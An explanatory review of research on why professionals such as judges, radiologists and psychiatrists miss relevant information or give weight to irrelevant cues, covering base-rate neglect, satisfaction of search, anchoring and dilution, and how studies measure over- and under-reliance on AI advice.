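# Why professionals overlook or misweigh information, and whether AI advice helps

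## What counts as using information well or badly?

Doctors, judges, recruiters and other professionals reach conclusions about particular cases from incomplete information. A radiologist decides whether a shadow on a chest X-ray is a tumour, and a judge decides whether a defendant can go home before trial. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists study how well people make such judgements, where they go wrong, and whether decision aids help. A decision aid is anything that supports a judgement, such as a paper checklist, a statistical risk score or an AI system.

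Two complaints about professionals recur in this research: they miss facts that should decide a case, and they give weight to facts that should not count. Testing either complaint requires a standard for which facts matter and how much each should affect the conclusion.

### The information in a bail hearing

At a bail hearing in the United States, a judge has to predict whether a defendant who is released will come back to court and stay out of trouble. Some courts give the judge a score from a statistical tool, such as the Public Safety Assessment, which adds up points for nine factors. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in the criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) sort the information at such a hearing into three groups.

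X stands for recorded cues. A cue is a single piece of information about the case, such as the defendant's age, the charges or earlier convictions. Both the judge and the tool use these. U stands for cues that only the judge has, because nobody entered them in the data. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's examples are an expression of remorse and a gang tattoo. ε (epsilon) covers noticeable signals that predict little or nothing, such as the defendant's demeanour, along with influences like the judge's fatigue.

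In symbols, the tool's prediction is f(X) and the judge's is g(X, U, ε), where f and g are the functions that turn information into a prediction. So the judge has an advantage, U, and a handicap, ε. The functions also differ, because a person may weigh a prior conviction differently at different times, while a formula always gives it the same weight.

A judge can use information badly either by giving too little weight to something in X or U, or by giving too much weight to something in ε. Weight here means how much a cue moves the final judgement. Any weight is too much for an irrelevant signal, but a weak signal can support a little.

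Judges have difficulty telling relevant information that isn't in the recorded data (U) from irrelevant influences (ε). Remorse belongs to U and demeanour to ε, but a judge mostly infers remorse from demeanour. Only data on outcomes can settle whether such a cue predicts anything. When a radiologist reads a chest X-ray, the image and the patient's age belong to the recorded data (X), a remark the patient made in the corridor may belong to U, and a memorable tumour the radiologist found in another patient an hour earlier belongs to ε.

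### Bias and noise

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call ε "noise". In research on judgement, the word more often means unwanted scatter in the judgements themselves, where different people, or the same person on different days, judge similar cases differently. Bias is error in the same direction across similar cases.

Suppose a defendant's true risk of missing court is 30%, and three judges put it at 40%, 50% and 60%. Their average is 50%, so as a group they have a bias of 20 points. They also disagree with one another, and that is noise. The two add up in a simple way if one squares the errors:

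average squared error = bias² + noise²

Here noise² is the average squared distance of the three estimates from their own mean. The squared errors are 100, 400 and 900, which average about 467. Bias accounts for 400 of that and noise for the other 67.

Bias and noise need different remedies. Averaging several judges' estimates reduces noise but not a bias they share. If the estimates are 20 points too high on average, subtracting 20 from each removes the bias, but the judges still disagree as much as before. An irrelevant signal can cause either kind of error. If most judges overrate the risk of defendants from one ethnic group, the result is bias. If judges are harsher when tired, and they tire at different times, much of the resulting error is noise. Noise is also easier to detect than bias, because when two judges read the same file and disagree, at least one of them is wrong, even when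 the right answer is unknown.

### How much weight a cue should get

The usual standard is the Bayesian benchmark, the judgement a person would reach by combining all the available evidence according to the laws of probability. The calculation starts from the base rate, how common an outcome is before anything is known about the particular case.

Suppose 200 of every 1,000 released defendants fail to return to court, a base rate of 20%. One defendant's file shows an earlier missed court date. So do the files of 60% of the people who fail to return (120 of 200) and 15% of those who do return (120 of 800). Of the 240 people with an earlier missed date, 120 fail to return, so this defendant's risk is 50%. Someone who notices only that an earlier missed date is typical of people who fail to return will guess higher than 50%. This mistake is called base-rate neglect, and experimenters have found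 it in judges.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer faster with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. The starting odds of failing to return are 1 to 4. A missed date is four times as common among those who fail to return as among those who do return (60% against 15%), so multiplying by four gives odds of 1 to 1. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The base rate gives log-odds of −1.39, the missed date adds 1.39, and the total is zero, which is a 50% chance.

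A second cue, a steady job, is half as common among people who fail to return as among those who return. It contributes −0.69, which lowers the risk to 33%. Adding the contributions assumes that the cues are independent among people with the same outcome. If people with steady jobs also tend not to have missed dates, adding both cues in full counts some of the evidence twice. The same can happen when a judge reads a criminal record and then adds a risk score computed from that record.

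On this scale an irrelevant signal contributes zero, and the two kinds of bad use can be compared. A judge who overlooks the job ends at 50%, as does one who notices both the job and a sullen manner but treats the manner as doubling the odds. Researchers cannot tell from a single judgement which error produced it, so they have to change one cue at a time or compare many cases.

Judges are not expected to do this arithmetic in court. The benchmark measures how well their judgement fits the evidence they had. If a judge estimates a 33% chance that a defendant won't return to court, releases them, and they never return, the judge has not necessarily made a mistake.

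### Three questions about a decision aid

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions about decision aids that people often conflate: whether the aid is accurate, whether it beats the expert, and whether the expert decides better with it. An accurate aid may do no better than the expert, and one that does better can still fail to improve the expert's decisions, because the expert ignores it or follows it in the wrong cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi repeat a comparison with drug testing, in which evidence of accuracy corresponds to an early safety study and evidence on aided decisions to a large trial that measures patient outcomes.

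Even accuracy can mislead. If fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a tool that predicts "no" for everybody is right more than 95% of the time but is useless. Researchers therefore prefer a measure called the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffends than to a randomly chosen person who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A 2021 review by Desmarais and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools.

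AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk, so an evaluation should also measure calibration, which is how closely the tool's stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a tool is calibrated, about 10% of the people it rates at a 10% risk reoffend. Calibration alone is not enough, because a tool that gave every defendant the base rate would be perfectly calibrated but would not distinguish higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones.

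Comparing the aid with the expert requires knowing what the expert predicted, but court records contain only the judge's decisions, and they have no outcomes for the people the judge detained. A decision also depends on how the judge weighs the possible errors. Two judges may agree that a defendant's risk is 35% and still disagree about release, without either misusing the information, because one is more concerned about a new crime and the other about jailing someone who would have stayed out of trouble.

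There are two standards for judging whether experts decide better with AI advice. The lower one is that people with the advice outperform people without it. Steyvers and Kumar (2024) point out in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that many studies meet this standard only because the AI was more accurate than the people, so anyone could have improved by copying it. The higher standard is complementarity, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone.

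Complementarity may be out of reach however sensibly people behave. If the AI is far more accurate and the person's correct answers mostly overlap with its own, the person has little to add. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews and found that even a perfectly rational user would have done only marginally better than the AI alone. A hospital choosing whether to buy a tool may reasonably care about whether its doctors do better with it than without it, but complementarity matters to anybody who claims that a human in the loop makes the AI's decisions better.

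### Four outcomes of advice

When an expert receives a yes-or-no recommendation, the advice is right or wrong and the expert follows or rejects it.

| | Expert follows the advice | Expert rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Correct override |

Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting or discounting right advice. Correct acceptance and correct override both end in a right decision, so *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) uses the correctness of the final decision as its main measure of appropriate reliance, then splits the result into these four outcomes. When the judgement is a number, researchers instead measure how far people move towards the advice.

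Over-reliance and under-reliance need to be measured separately because two people can be equally accurate while making different errors. In an example adapted from *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025), an AI is right in seven cases out of ten. One doctor follows it in only three cases, all ones where it is right, and overrides it in the rest. She gets those three right, plus the three where the AI is wrong, for an accuracy of 60%. A second doctor follows it in nine cases and overrides it in one where it is right, and he also scores 60%. Her four errors are all under-reliance, while three of his are over-reliance and one is under-reliance. Advice to trust the AI more would therefore help her but do little for him.

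Nor does it help to know only how often people follow the advice. Someone who follows this AI in seven cases out of ten can end up anywhere from 40% to 100% correct, depending on which seven. If the choice is unrelated to whether the advice is right, the expected accuracy is

r × p + (1 − r) × (1 − p)

where p is the AI's accuracy and r the share of advice the person follows. With both at 0.7 this comes to 58%, well below the 70% available from following the AI every time. Discretion lowers accuracy unless the person has some ability to tell good advice from bad.

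Counting only one kind of error is also misleading, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every mistake the AI makes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore calls for measuring both how often people catch errors and how often they leave correct output alone. Many studies don't measure both. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on the subject and found that 16 reported accuracy, 13 over-reliance and only 8 under-reliance. Twenty of the 22 used lay participants, so even the well-measured results may not apply to doctors and judges.

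A further difficulty is that agreement with the AI need not be reliance. A radiologist who had already seen the tumour gains nothing from a tool that also marks it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people for a judgement before the advice as well as after it, and count only the cases in which the first judgement and the advice differ. They compute two rates:

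- relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong and the advice right, the share in which the person switched;
- relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right and the advice wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

Schemmer and colleagues tested these measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Among those who saw the advice without explanations, relative AI reliance was about 30% and relative self-reliance about 72%. The researchers interpret this as a good ability to resist wrong advice, combined with considerable under-reliance on the AI. But these people switched to the AI's answer about 30% of the time when it was right and about 28% of the time when it was wrong. The similar rates suggest that they were stubborn and could hardly tell good advice from bad.

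The participants' stubbornness may have been reasonable. The experimenters had picked the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half of them, and participants working alone were right on about 55%, so ignoring the AI altogether would have been a decent policy. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes outcome-graded reliance, which is appropriate if the advice turns out to be right, from strategy-graded reliance, which is appropriate if the person follows the AI when it can be expected to do better than they would. If two identical loan applications get the same recommendation and one borrower repays while the other defaults, then graded by outcome, following the advice was appropriate for one application and inappropriate for the other, though no lender could have told them apart. So a single instance of over-reliance, in the sense of accepting wrong advice,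 doesn't prove bad judgement. A pattern across many cases, set against what the person could have known, is stronger evidence.

Guo and colleagues turn that idea into a measurement by calculating how well an ideal decision-maker would have done by choosing, case by case, between the person's own answer and the AI's. They then divide the person's shortfall into the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely overall and the loss from following it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss.

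Guo and colleagues applied this to an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The researchers who ran it had suspected over-reliance, and participants did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have. But this excess hurt their performance very little. Most of their shortfall from the ideal came from following the AI on the wrong questions. The size of that shortfall is somewhat uncertain because Guo and colleagues estimated the ideal from the same answers they were grading, which exaggerates what anyone could have achieved. A coarser estimate designed to avoid this problem supported the same conclusions.

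## Why do professionals miss information that matters?

Information affects a professional's judgement only if they find it, recognise it and think it worth using. A radiologist may stop looking before reaching a tumour, or look straight at it without noticing it. A psychiatrist may never ask for the test result that would overturn a diagnosis, and a judge may read the whole file but base the decision on only two facts. These failures have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

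Professionals miss some information simply because it is very hard to see. *Incidental Malignancies in the Emergency Department* (2026) covers 15,347 CT reports from one hospital, including those of 25 patients with a cancer nobody had been looking for. Emergency doctors missed nine of the 25 cancers during the visit. Ten emergency physicians later read those nine scans off duty, and none of them found the cancer in three of the scans. Closer attention would probably not have prevented those three misses, but a radiologist's training might have.

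### Looking without noticing

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something fully visible but unexpected while concentrating on a task. In the best-known medical demonstration, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of chest CT images for lung nodules, which are small growths that may be cancerous. In the last set, the researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty radiologists missed it, and eye tracking showed that more than half of them had looked directly at it.

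The usual explanation is that people miss things because they tune their attention to what the task requires. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding et al., 2024) describes laboratory experiments in which people tracked black shapes on a screen and ignored white ones. They noticed an unexpected dark grey shape more often than a light grey one, and the pattern reversed when they tracked the white shapes. A radiologist searching for pale nodules may likewise tend to overlook something dark.

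Radiologists looking for one thing can miss medically important findings, not just an irrelevant gorilla. Williams and colleagues asked 50 radiologists to look for lung nodules in a series of scans, the last of which also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Of these radiologists, 66% missed the mass and 30% missed the lymph nodes. When the researchers asked another 30 radiologists to look for a wider range of abnormalities, only 3% missed the mass. The first group evidently had the skill to see the mass but had narrowed their search to nodules.

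Experience helps professionals notice some unexpected things but not others. In an online survey that Hults and colleagues review, 699 anaesthetists and trainees saw a chest X-ray with a gorilla's head in the shadow of the heart. Only 34 reported it, and long-serving doctors did no better than newcomers, since practice doesn't teach anaesthetists to expect such an image. Experience did help police officers, who learn to expect guns. In a simulated traffic stop, 58% of trainees missed a gun lying on the dashboard, compared with a third of experienced officers.

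Equipment that helps with the main task can also narrow attention. In one experiment, surgeons and trainees steered an endoscope through a model of a human head. Those who saw the outlines of arteries and nerves laid over the picture steered more accurately, but only 1 of 15 noticed either a stray screw or a displaced optic nerve, compared with 12 of 17 who had the ordinary view. Another team found no such effect when surgeons only watched a video with an overlay, but viewers in that study did notice less when they were busier. Of those who only watched, 47% noticed a stray swab, compared with 8% of those who also had to count instrument movements. The overlay in the first experiment may therefore have made surgeons miss things by giving them more to manage.

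"Blindness" may be too strong a word for some of these failures. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 25,000 lay people. In one, participants judged a briefly flashed cross while a red line appeared off to one side. About 29% said they had noticed nothing unusual, but 64% of those people then correctly guessed which side the line had been on, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Trials with no extra object showed that people were generally reluctant to say they had noticed something. So some people who "missed" an object had probably registered a trace of it without reporting it. The endoscope experiment is consistent with this, because only four of the 32 participants mentioned anything unusual until the researchers asked about specific objects. A finding that a surgeon half saw but did not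 report is still missed as far as the patient is concerned, but a direct question might recover it.

### Stopping after the first finding

A 48-year-old woman had a mammogram because of a lump in her right breast, and her doctors found a cancer there. A later CT scan revealed a second cancer in the left breast. When the doctors looked at the mammogram again, they saw a sign of the second cancer that they had overlooked. *Why we still miss breast cancers* (2026) uses this case to illustrate satisfaction of search, the tendency to miss a second abnormality after finding a first.

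The name "satisfaction of search" reflects a 1960s theory that a reader who has found something feels satisfied and stops looking. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) describes two rival theories. One is that finding an abnormality primes the reader to look for more of the same kind. In a simulated baggage check, people missed fewer second items when both items were identical. The other is that the first finding takes up attention and memory. In support of this, people missed fewer second targets when the first vanished from the screen once they had found it.

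Early stopping long had the weakest support of the three explanations. In 1991 Berbaum and colleagues timed radiologists and found that they spent as long on chest X-rays with two abnormalities as on those with one. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* calls the idea of early stopping incorrect. But total time is a poor test, because examining and reporting the first abnormality also takes time. In a later study of CT scans, Berbaum's team added an obvious nodule to some scans. Readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained the nodule and 12 seconds less on all the others.

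In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) have since found clearer evidence that people stop searching early once they have found something. They hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of dense forest, some easy to spot and some faint, and tested 60 lay people and 18 radiologists. The radiologists found 68.5% of the faint faces when they appeared alone, but 50% of the same faces when the picture also contained an obvious one. Radiologists who missed a faint face had spent about 32 seconds on the picture if they had found nothing, and about 21 seconds if they had found the obvious face. Among the lay participants, those who kept looking longest after a first find found the most faint faces.

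The usual way of measuring the effect exaggerates it, as Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020) pointed out in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*. Researchers often count only the pictures in which people found the obvious target first. This excludes pictures in which the faint target was easy enough to find first, so the remaining faint targets are harder than average. After correcting for this, Hollingworth and colleagues calculated that the radiologists should have found about 66% of the faint faces if finding the obvious one had done no harm. The radiologists actually found 47%. However, the experiment used faces rather than tumours, and its goal of 30 seconds per picture may have encouraged people to move on, though radiologists at work are also short of time.

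### Rare findings

In breast screening, about 3 women in 1,000 have cancer, so a radiologist reads hundreds of normal mammograms for each abnormal one. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether this rarity causes misses. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital, which raised the share of cancers to only about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, half of them with cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory.

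The radiologists knew in the laboratory that no patient depended on them, so the two settings differed in more than the rarity of the target. But the same pattern appears in laboratory searches where only the target's frequency changes. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of trials, 16% when they appeared in 10%, and 30% when they appeared in 1%.

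When targets are rare, people give up the search sooner and are less willing to call an ambiguous shape a target. The second change is reasonable. Suppose a certain kind of shadow is ten times as common in women with cancer as in women without. If half the women have cancer, a woman with the shadow has 10 to 1 odds of cancer, or a 91% chance. If 3 in 1,000 do, her chance is about 3%. A radiologist who hesitates more over the shadow in the clinic, where cancer is rare, is therefore moving towards the Bayesian benchmark. Evans and colleagues accept that this habit is sensible in most of life, but in screening a missed cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary follow-up, so a 3% chance may be reason enough to call the woman back. Giving up early is harder to defend, because the radiologist may never see the shadow.

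### Ignoring the base rate

Doctors interpreting a test result on paper often make the opposite mistake and treat a rare disease as if it were common. In *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (2007), Gigerenzer and colleagues describe asking 160 gynaecologists how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have breast cancer. They told the gynaecologists that 1% of women have breast cancer, and that a mammogram is positive for 90% of women with cancer and 9% of women without it.

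Only 21% of the gynaecologists picked the best of the four answers (10%), slightly fewer than if they had guessed at random. Most chose 81% or 90%, which suggests that they confused the chance of a positive test given cancer with the chance of cancer given a positive test.

The problem becomes much easier as a count of people:

- Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 9 of them test positive.
- Of the 990 without cancer, about 89 test positive.
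- So 98 women test positive, and 9 of them have cancer, which is about 9%.

Gigerenzer calls such counts natural frequencies. They help because they already include the base rate. The figures of 90% and 9% are the same whether a disease is common or rare, so the reader has to account for the base rate by multiplying. The counts of 9 and 89 already reflect how few women have cancer, so the reader only has to divide 9 by 98. At a rate of 3 cancers per 1,000 women screened, about 3 women with cancer and 90 without would test positive, and the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer would be about 3%.

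Immediately after a training session on translating percentages into counts, 87% of the gynaecologists chose the right answer to a multiple-choice question. McDowell and Jacobs (2017) pooled decades of experiments, mostly with people who had no such training, and found that about 4% solved problems of this kind when they saw percentages and about 24% when they saw counts, known as natural frequencies. Counts help a good deal, but most people still fail without instruction.

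How each group learned the base rate may explain why the gynaecologists had trouble with it and the radiologists seemed sensitive to it. Radiologists learn how rare cancer is by reading thousands of normal scans, while the gynaecologists were given the rate as one of three percentages. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, suggest another way to help doctors account for the base rate, which is to give it to them explicitly as the starting point for their estimate.

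### Settling on a diagnosis too early

Doctors form a first idea of what is wrong within moments of meeting a patient, and they need one to decide what to ask next. Premature closure means treating that idea as settled before the evidence justifies it. Confirmation bias, which often goes with it, is the tendency to seek evidence for a favoured explanation and discount evidence against it.

In *Confirmation bias*, Mendel, Traut-Mattausch and colleagues (2011) gave 75 psychiatrists a short description of a 65-year-old man who had taken an overdose of sleeping pills and was often close to tears. They wrote it to make readers suspect severe depression, and 97% did. The psychiatrists could then ask for up to 12 further pieces of information, after seeing a one-line summary of each that showed which diagnosis it favoured. Six favoured depression and six favoured Alzheimer's disease. The full texts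 contained strong evidence for Alzheimer's, the correct diagnosis, and only weak evidence for depression.

| What the psychiatrist mostly asked for | Psychiatrists | Wrong final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the first diagnosis | 10 | 7 (70%) |
| Equal amounts for and against | 32 | 15 (47%) |
| Evidence against the first diagnosis | 33 | 9 (27%) |

Psychiatrists who looked for confirmation did worst, and less experienced ones were more likely to search that way. But only 10 of the 75 psychiatrists looked for confirmation, and they made 7 of the 31 wrong diagnoses. Those who made the other 24 had asked for at least as much evidence against their first idea as for it. Some of them may have read too little, since psychiatrists who asked for six items or fewer were less accurate. Others presumably read the contrary evidence but gave it too little weight, and telling them to look for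 it would not help. The psychiatrists also chose how to search, so those who looked for contrary evidence may simply have been better diagnosticians.

The wrong diagnosis affected treatment in the experiment. Of the psychiatrists who recognised Alzheimer's, 93% recommended a dementia drug, while none of those who diagnosed depression did.

Doctors can also start with a diagnosis that has already been suggested to them. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, studied emergency patients with heart failure who were short of breath. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that can kill. The researchers compared patients whose recorded reason for the visit mentioned heart failure with patients whose recorded reason was broader. According to a UCLA Health summary, which puts the number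 of patients at 108,000, the researchers concluded that focusing on such an early piece of information can delay testing for an embolism.

The medical newsletter JournalFeed objects that staff probably did not mention heart failure at random. Earlier admissions for worsening heart failure were much more common among patients whose heart failure was mentioned than among the others (43.6% against 25.5%). If staff mentioned heart failure when it was the likelier cause, some of the difference in testing reflected good judgement. The study's size makes chance an unlikely explanation for the delay, but does not rule out this difference between the patients.

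### Cues that nobody tracks

Mistakes like these may persist with practice, even when people see how their cases turn out. The economist Joshua Schwartzstein showed why in *Selective Attention and Learning* (2014). In his model, a person predicts an outcome from several cues, but attention takes effort, so the person attends only to cues that seem likely to matter. The person doesn't remember the ignored cues and so can't compare them with the outcomes. If the person wrongly believed at the start that a cue was useless, experience never corrects that belief.

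Ignoring a cue that matters can lead a professional to give too much weight to one that doesn't. Suppose a doctor wants to predict which patients will fall after going home. In this invented example, 40% of patients who take sedatives fall, compared with 10% of those who don't, whatever their age. Sedatives are taken by 70% of patients over 80 and 20% of younger patients, so 31% of the over-80s fall, compared with 16% of the younger patients. A doctor who ignores sedatives will conclude that age nearly doubles the risk, when it has no effect of its own. Seeing more patients will seem to confirm this belief.

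Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein tested the idea on Indonesian seaweed farmers in *Learning Through Noticing* (2014). The farmers grow seaweed by cutting it into pieces, called pods, and tying them to lines in the sea. Most could describe the spacing of their lines and pods but could not say how large their pods were, though they had cut thousands. The researchers ran trials on the farmers' own plots and found that a different pod size would have raised their incomes. The farmers took part in the trials and had access to the results, but they changed their methods only after the researchers gave them a summary that showed how yield varied with pod size.

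Farmers see every harvest, which makes this a strong test of learning from experience. Many other professionals get less feedback. An emergency doctor who sends a patient home may never hear what happened, and a recruiter learns nothing about the applicants the firm turned down. Schwartzstein's model implies that better feedback alone would not be enough for them either. Someone would also have to record the cue they neglected and show them that it mattered.

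### Deciding by a simple rule

Some professionals know a fact and say they consider it, but their decisions don't reflect it. American judges claim to consider the charges and the defendant's record, employment and local ties when they set bail. A 1975 study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found that the judges appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation.

Dhami and Ayton (2001) studied the same kind of decision in an experiment. They compared several models of how the judges might be combining the facts, and a rule that used only two factors fit best for 75.5% of participants. The rule was noncompensatory, meaning that once one factor has settled the decision, no combination of others can reverse it. Dhami (2003) found similar rules in the records of two British courts. In one court, the first factor was whether the prosecution had opposed bail or asked for conditions.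 If it had, the court took the stricter course. If not, the next factor was what an earlier court had decided, followed by what the police had done.

Beebe (2006) found much the same in American trademark law. Federal courts apply tests with up to thirteen factors to decide whether consumers would confuse two brands. Only two seemed to affect the outcome: how similar the marks were and how closely related the goods were.

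A rule that predicts a judge's decisions well may not describe how the judge reached them, because the facts of a case often favor the same decision. A prosecutor is more likely to oppose bail for a defendant with a serious charge, a long record and no fixed address, so a judge who weighed all of these would often agree with the prosecutor. A two-factor rule would fit that judge's decisions too. Distinguishing this judge from one who uses only two factors requires cases in which the prosecutor's request conflicts with the rest of the file, and there may be few of them.

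Ignoring most of the facts may not make people's judgments much less accurate. Gigerenzer and other defenders of "fast and frugal heuristics" argue that a simple rule can be as accurate as weighing all the evidence, and sometimes more accurate. Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999) tested this on 20 prediction problems, such as which of two schools has the higher dropout rate. Their simple rule checked cues one at a time, starting with the best predictor, and based the answer on the first cue that distinguished the two schools. It used 2.4 cues on average and was right on 71% of new cases. Multiple regression, which weighs all the cues together, used 7.7 and was right on 68%. Regression had been slightly more accurate on the cases used to build both methods, but its weights partly reflected chance patterns that did not recur in the new cases.

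A simple rule does well when there are too few past cases to estimate many weights reliably. It also loses little accuracy when the cues it ignores mostly duplicate the ones it uses, or when one cue outweighs the rest combined. Suppose four cues can each raise or lower the log-odds that a defendant will flee, by 2.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. The last three add up to only 1.6, so they can never overturn the first. A judge who only needs to sort defendants into likely and unlikely to flee can stop after the first cue. But if there are three cues worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, the second and third together outweigh the first, and a judge who stops at the first will sometimes be wrong.

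These findings don't show that the judges in the bail studies decided well. The rule that beat regression used the most predictive cues, but a rule that fits judges' decisions shows only which cues they used, not how well those cues predict. American judges, for example, seem to rely on a poor cue when they give too much weight to the current charge. Judges who rely on a poor cue can decide as quickly as with any simple rule, but they are less accurate than a rule that uses good cues.

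Simple rules also work poorly when a cue is rare but decisive. A doctor who ignores a sign that appears in one patient in 500 loses little average accuracy, but may be wrong about nearly every patient who has it. Hults and colleagues cite a case in which 12 ophthalmologists had to look for a melanoma and rule it out, and 11 of them missed the signs of iron poisoning from a piece of metal.

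## Why do irrelevant details sway professional judgement?

Professionals who have found every relevant fact can still misjudge a case by giving weight to an irrelevant one. People are often influenced by a fact even when they recognise that it is irrelevant, so telling them to disregard it may not be enough.

### Anchoring

Anchoring is the drift of a numerical estimate towards a number the person has just considered. *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006), the best-known legal example, asked junior lawyers to sentence a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time. Each lawyer first set the prosecutor's demand by rolling dice, which were loaded to give either three or nine months. The lawyers said whether the demand was too low, too high or about right, and then chose a sentence. Those who had rolled nine gave nearly eight months on average, and those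 who had rolled three gave a little over five.

*Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) reports that 79% of the lawyers described the dice roll as irrelevant to their own sentence. In related experiments, experienced judges were no better at ignoring irrelevant details, though they felt more certain of their decisions. In one, a computer science student played the prosecutor, and judges who considered his demand for 34 months gave sentences almost eight months longer than judges who considered a demand for 12 months (Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, *Anchoring effect*).

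The dice experiment included only 52 lawyers, and journals are more likely to publish a small study if its result is striking. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) pooled 29 studies with 8,549 participants, about a quarter of them legal professionals or law students. It measured anchoring with d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. This was 0.58 between people who saw a number and people who saw none, and 0.91 between people who saw a high number and people who saw a low one. After a correction for unpublished studies, the figures fell to 0.40 and 0.62. A d of 0.62 means that the average person who saw the high number gave a longer sentence or a larger award than about 73% of those who saw the low one. Professionals were slightly less affected than lay people, but that difference could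 be due to chance.

Moving an estimate towards another number is reasonable when that number is informative. Suppose a judge estimates the cost of an injured person's future care at £100,000, and her estimates are typically off by £40,000. An independent expert, whose estimates are typically off by £20,000, puts the cost at £160,000. If neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated, the best combination weights each estimate by one divided by the square of its typical error. The expert's estimate then gets four times the weight of the judge's, which gives £148,000. If the £160,000 had come from a roll of dice, it would contain no information about the cost, and the judge should have stayed at £100,000.

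In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, Collins (2025) notes that someone pricing a four-bedroom house can sensibly start from the sale price of the three-bedroom house next door. He applies the same reasoning to AI advice, which can be a useful anchor if the system is accurate.

A professional with good judgement should be swayed more by more informative numbers. In the legal experiments, relevant numbers had only a slightly larger effect than irrelevant ones. Compared with seeing no number, the effect size (d) was 0.59 for numbers that Bystranowski and colleagues classed as relevant and 0.52 for those they classed as irrelevant. Their irrelevant group included figures that the law forbids judges to use but that may still be informative, which could explain part of the similarity.

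Psychologists disagree about why anchoring happens. One theory is that asking whether a nine-month sentence is right brings to mind the facts that would justify it, and these then dominate. Another is that the number doesn't change people's view of the case, only how they translate that view into months or money. In one experiment that Bystranowski and colleagues cite, a larger demand from the claimant raised the award without making the injury seem worse, which fits the second theory. But Englich cites the same experiment as evidence that a larger demand also made people think the defendant was more likely to have caused the injury, which is hard to explain with the second theory.

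Anchoring in general is well established. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which pools 2,601 results, finds a large effect even after correcting for extensive publication bias. The evidence is weaker for numbers that just happen to be in view, where the effect may be small or absent. The lawyers with the dice had to say whether their number was too high or too low, so their experiment doesn't show that a stray number on a case file would affect a sentence. The influence of arbitrary numbers on what people will pay also looks less secure than it once did, because later studies found weaker and less consistent effects than early ones (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020, *Anchoring in Economics*).

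### Dilution

An irrelevant detail can distort a judgement even when it favours neither conclusion. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley showed in 1981 that people rely less on an informative fact when it comes with uninformative ones, a pattern psychologists call the dilution effect. People predicted poor grades for a student who studied 3 hours a week and good grades for one who studied 31. Both predictions moved closer to the average when people also learned something irrelevant, such as how many plants the student kept.

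In *Accountability*, Tetlock and Boettger (1989) repeated the experiment with a fictional student called Robert at a university where the average grade was about 3.0. People who knew only his study hours predicted a grade 0.58 points away from that average. People who also read details such as that he was cheerful and played tennis or racquetball a few times a month predicted a grade only 0.32 points away. At least 80% of the students who had rated these details beforehand considered them worthless for predicting grades.

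One explanation is that people average evidence when they should add it. Suppose Robert's short study hours lower the log-odds that he will do well by 1.2, and two other facts contribute nothing:

- adding gives −1.2 + 0 + 0 = −1.2;
- averaging gives (−1.2 + 0 + 0) / 3 = −0.4.

Averaging would also make weak evidence for a conclusion reduce support for it. Someone with one fact worth 2.0 and another worth 0.4 should add them to get 2.4, but averaging them gives 1.2, which is lower than the 2.0 from the stronger fact alone.

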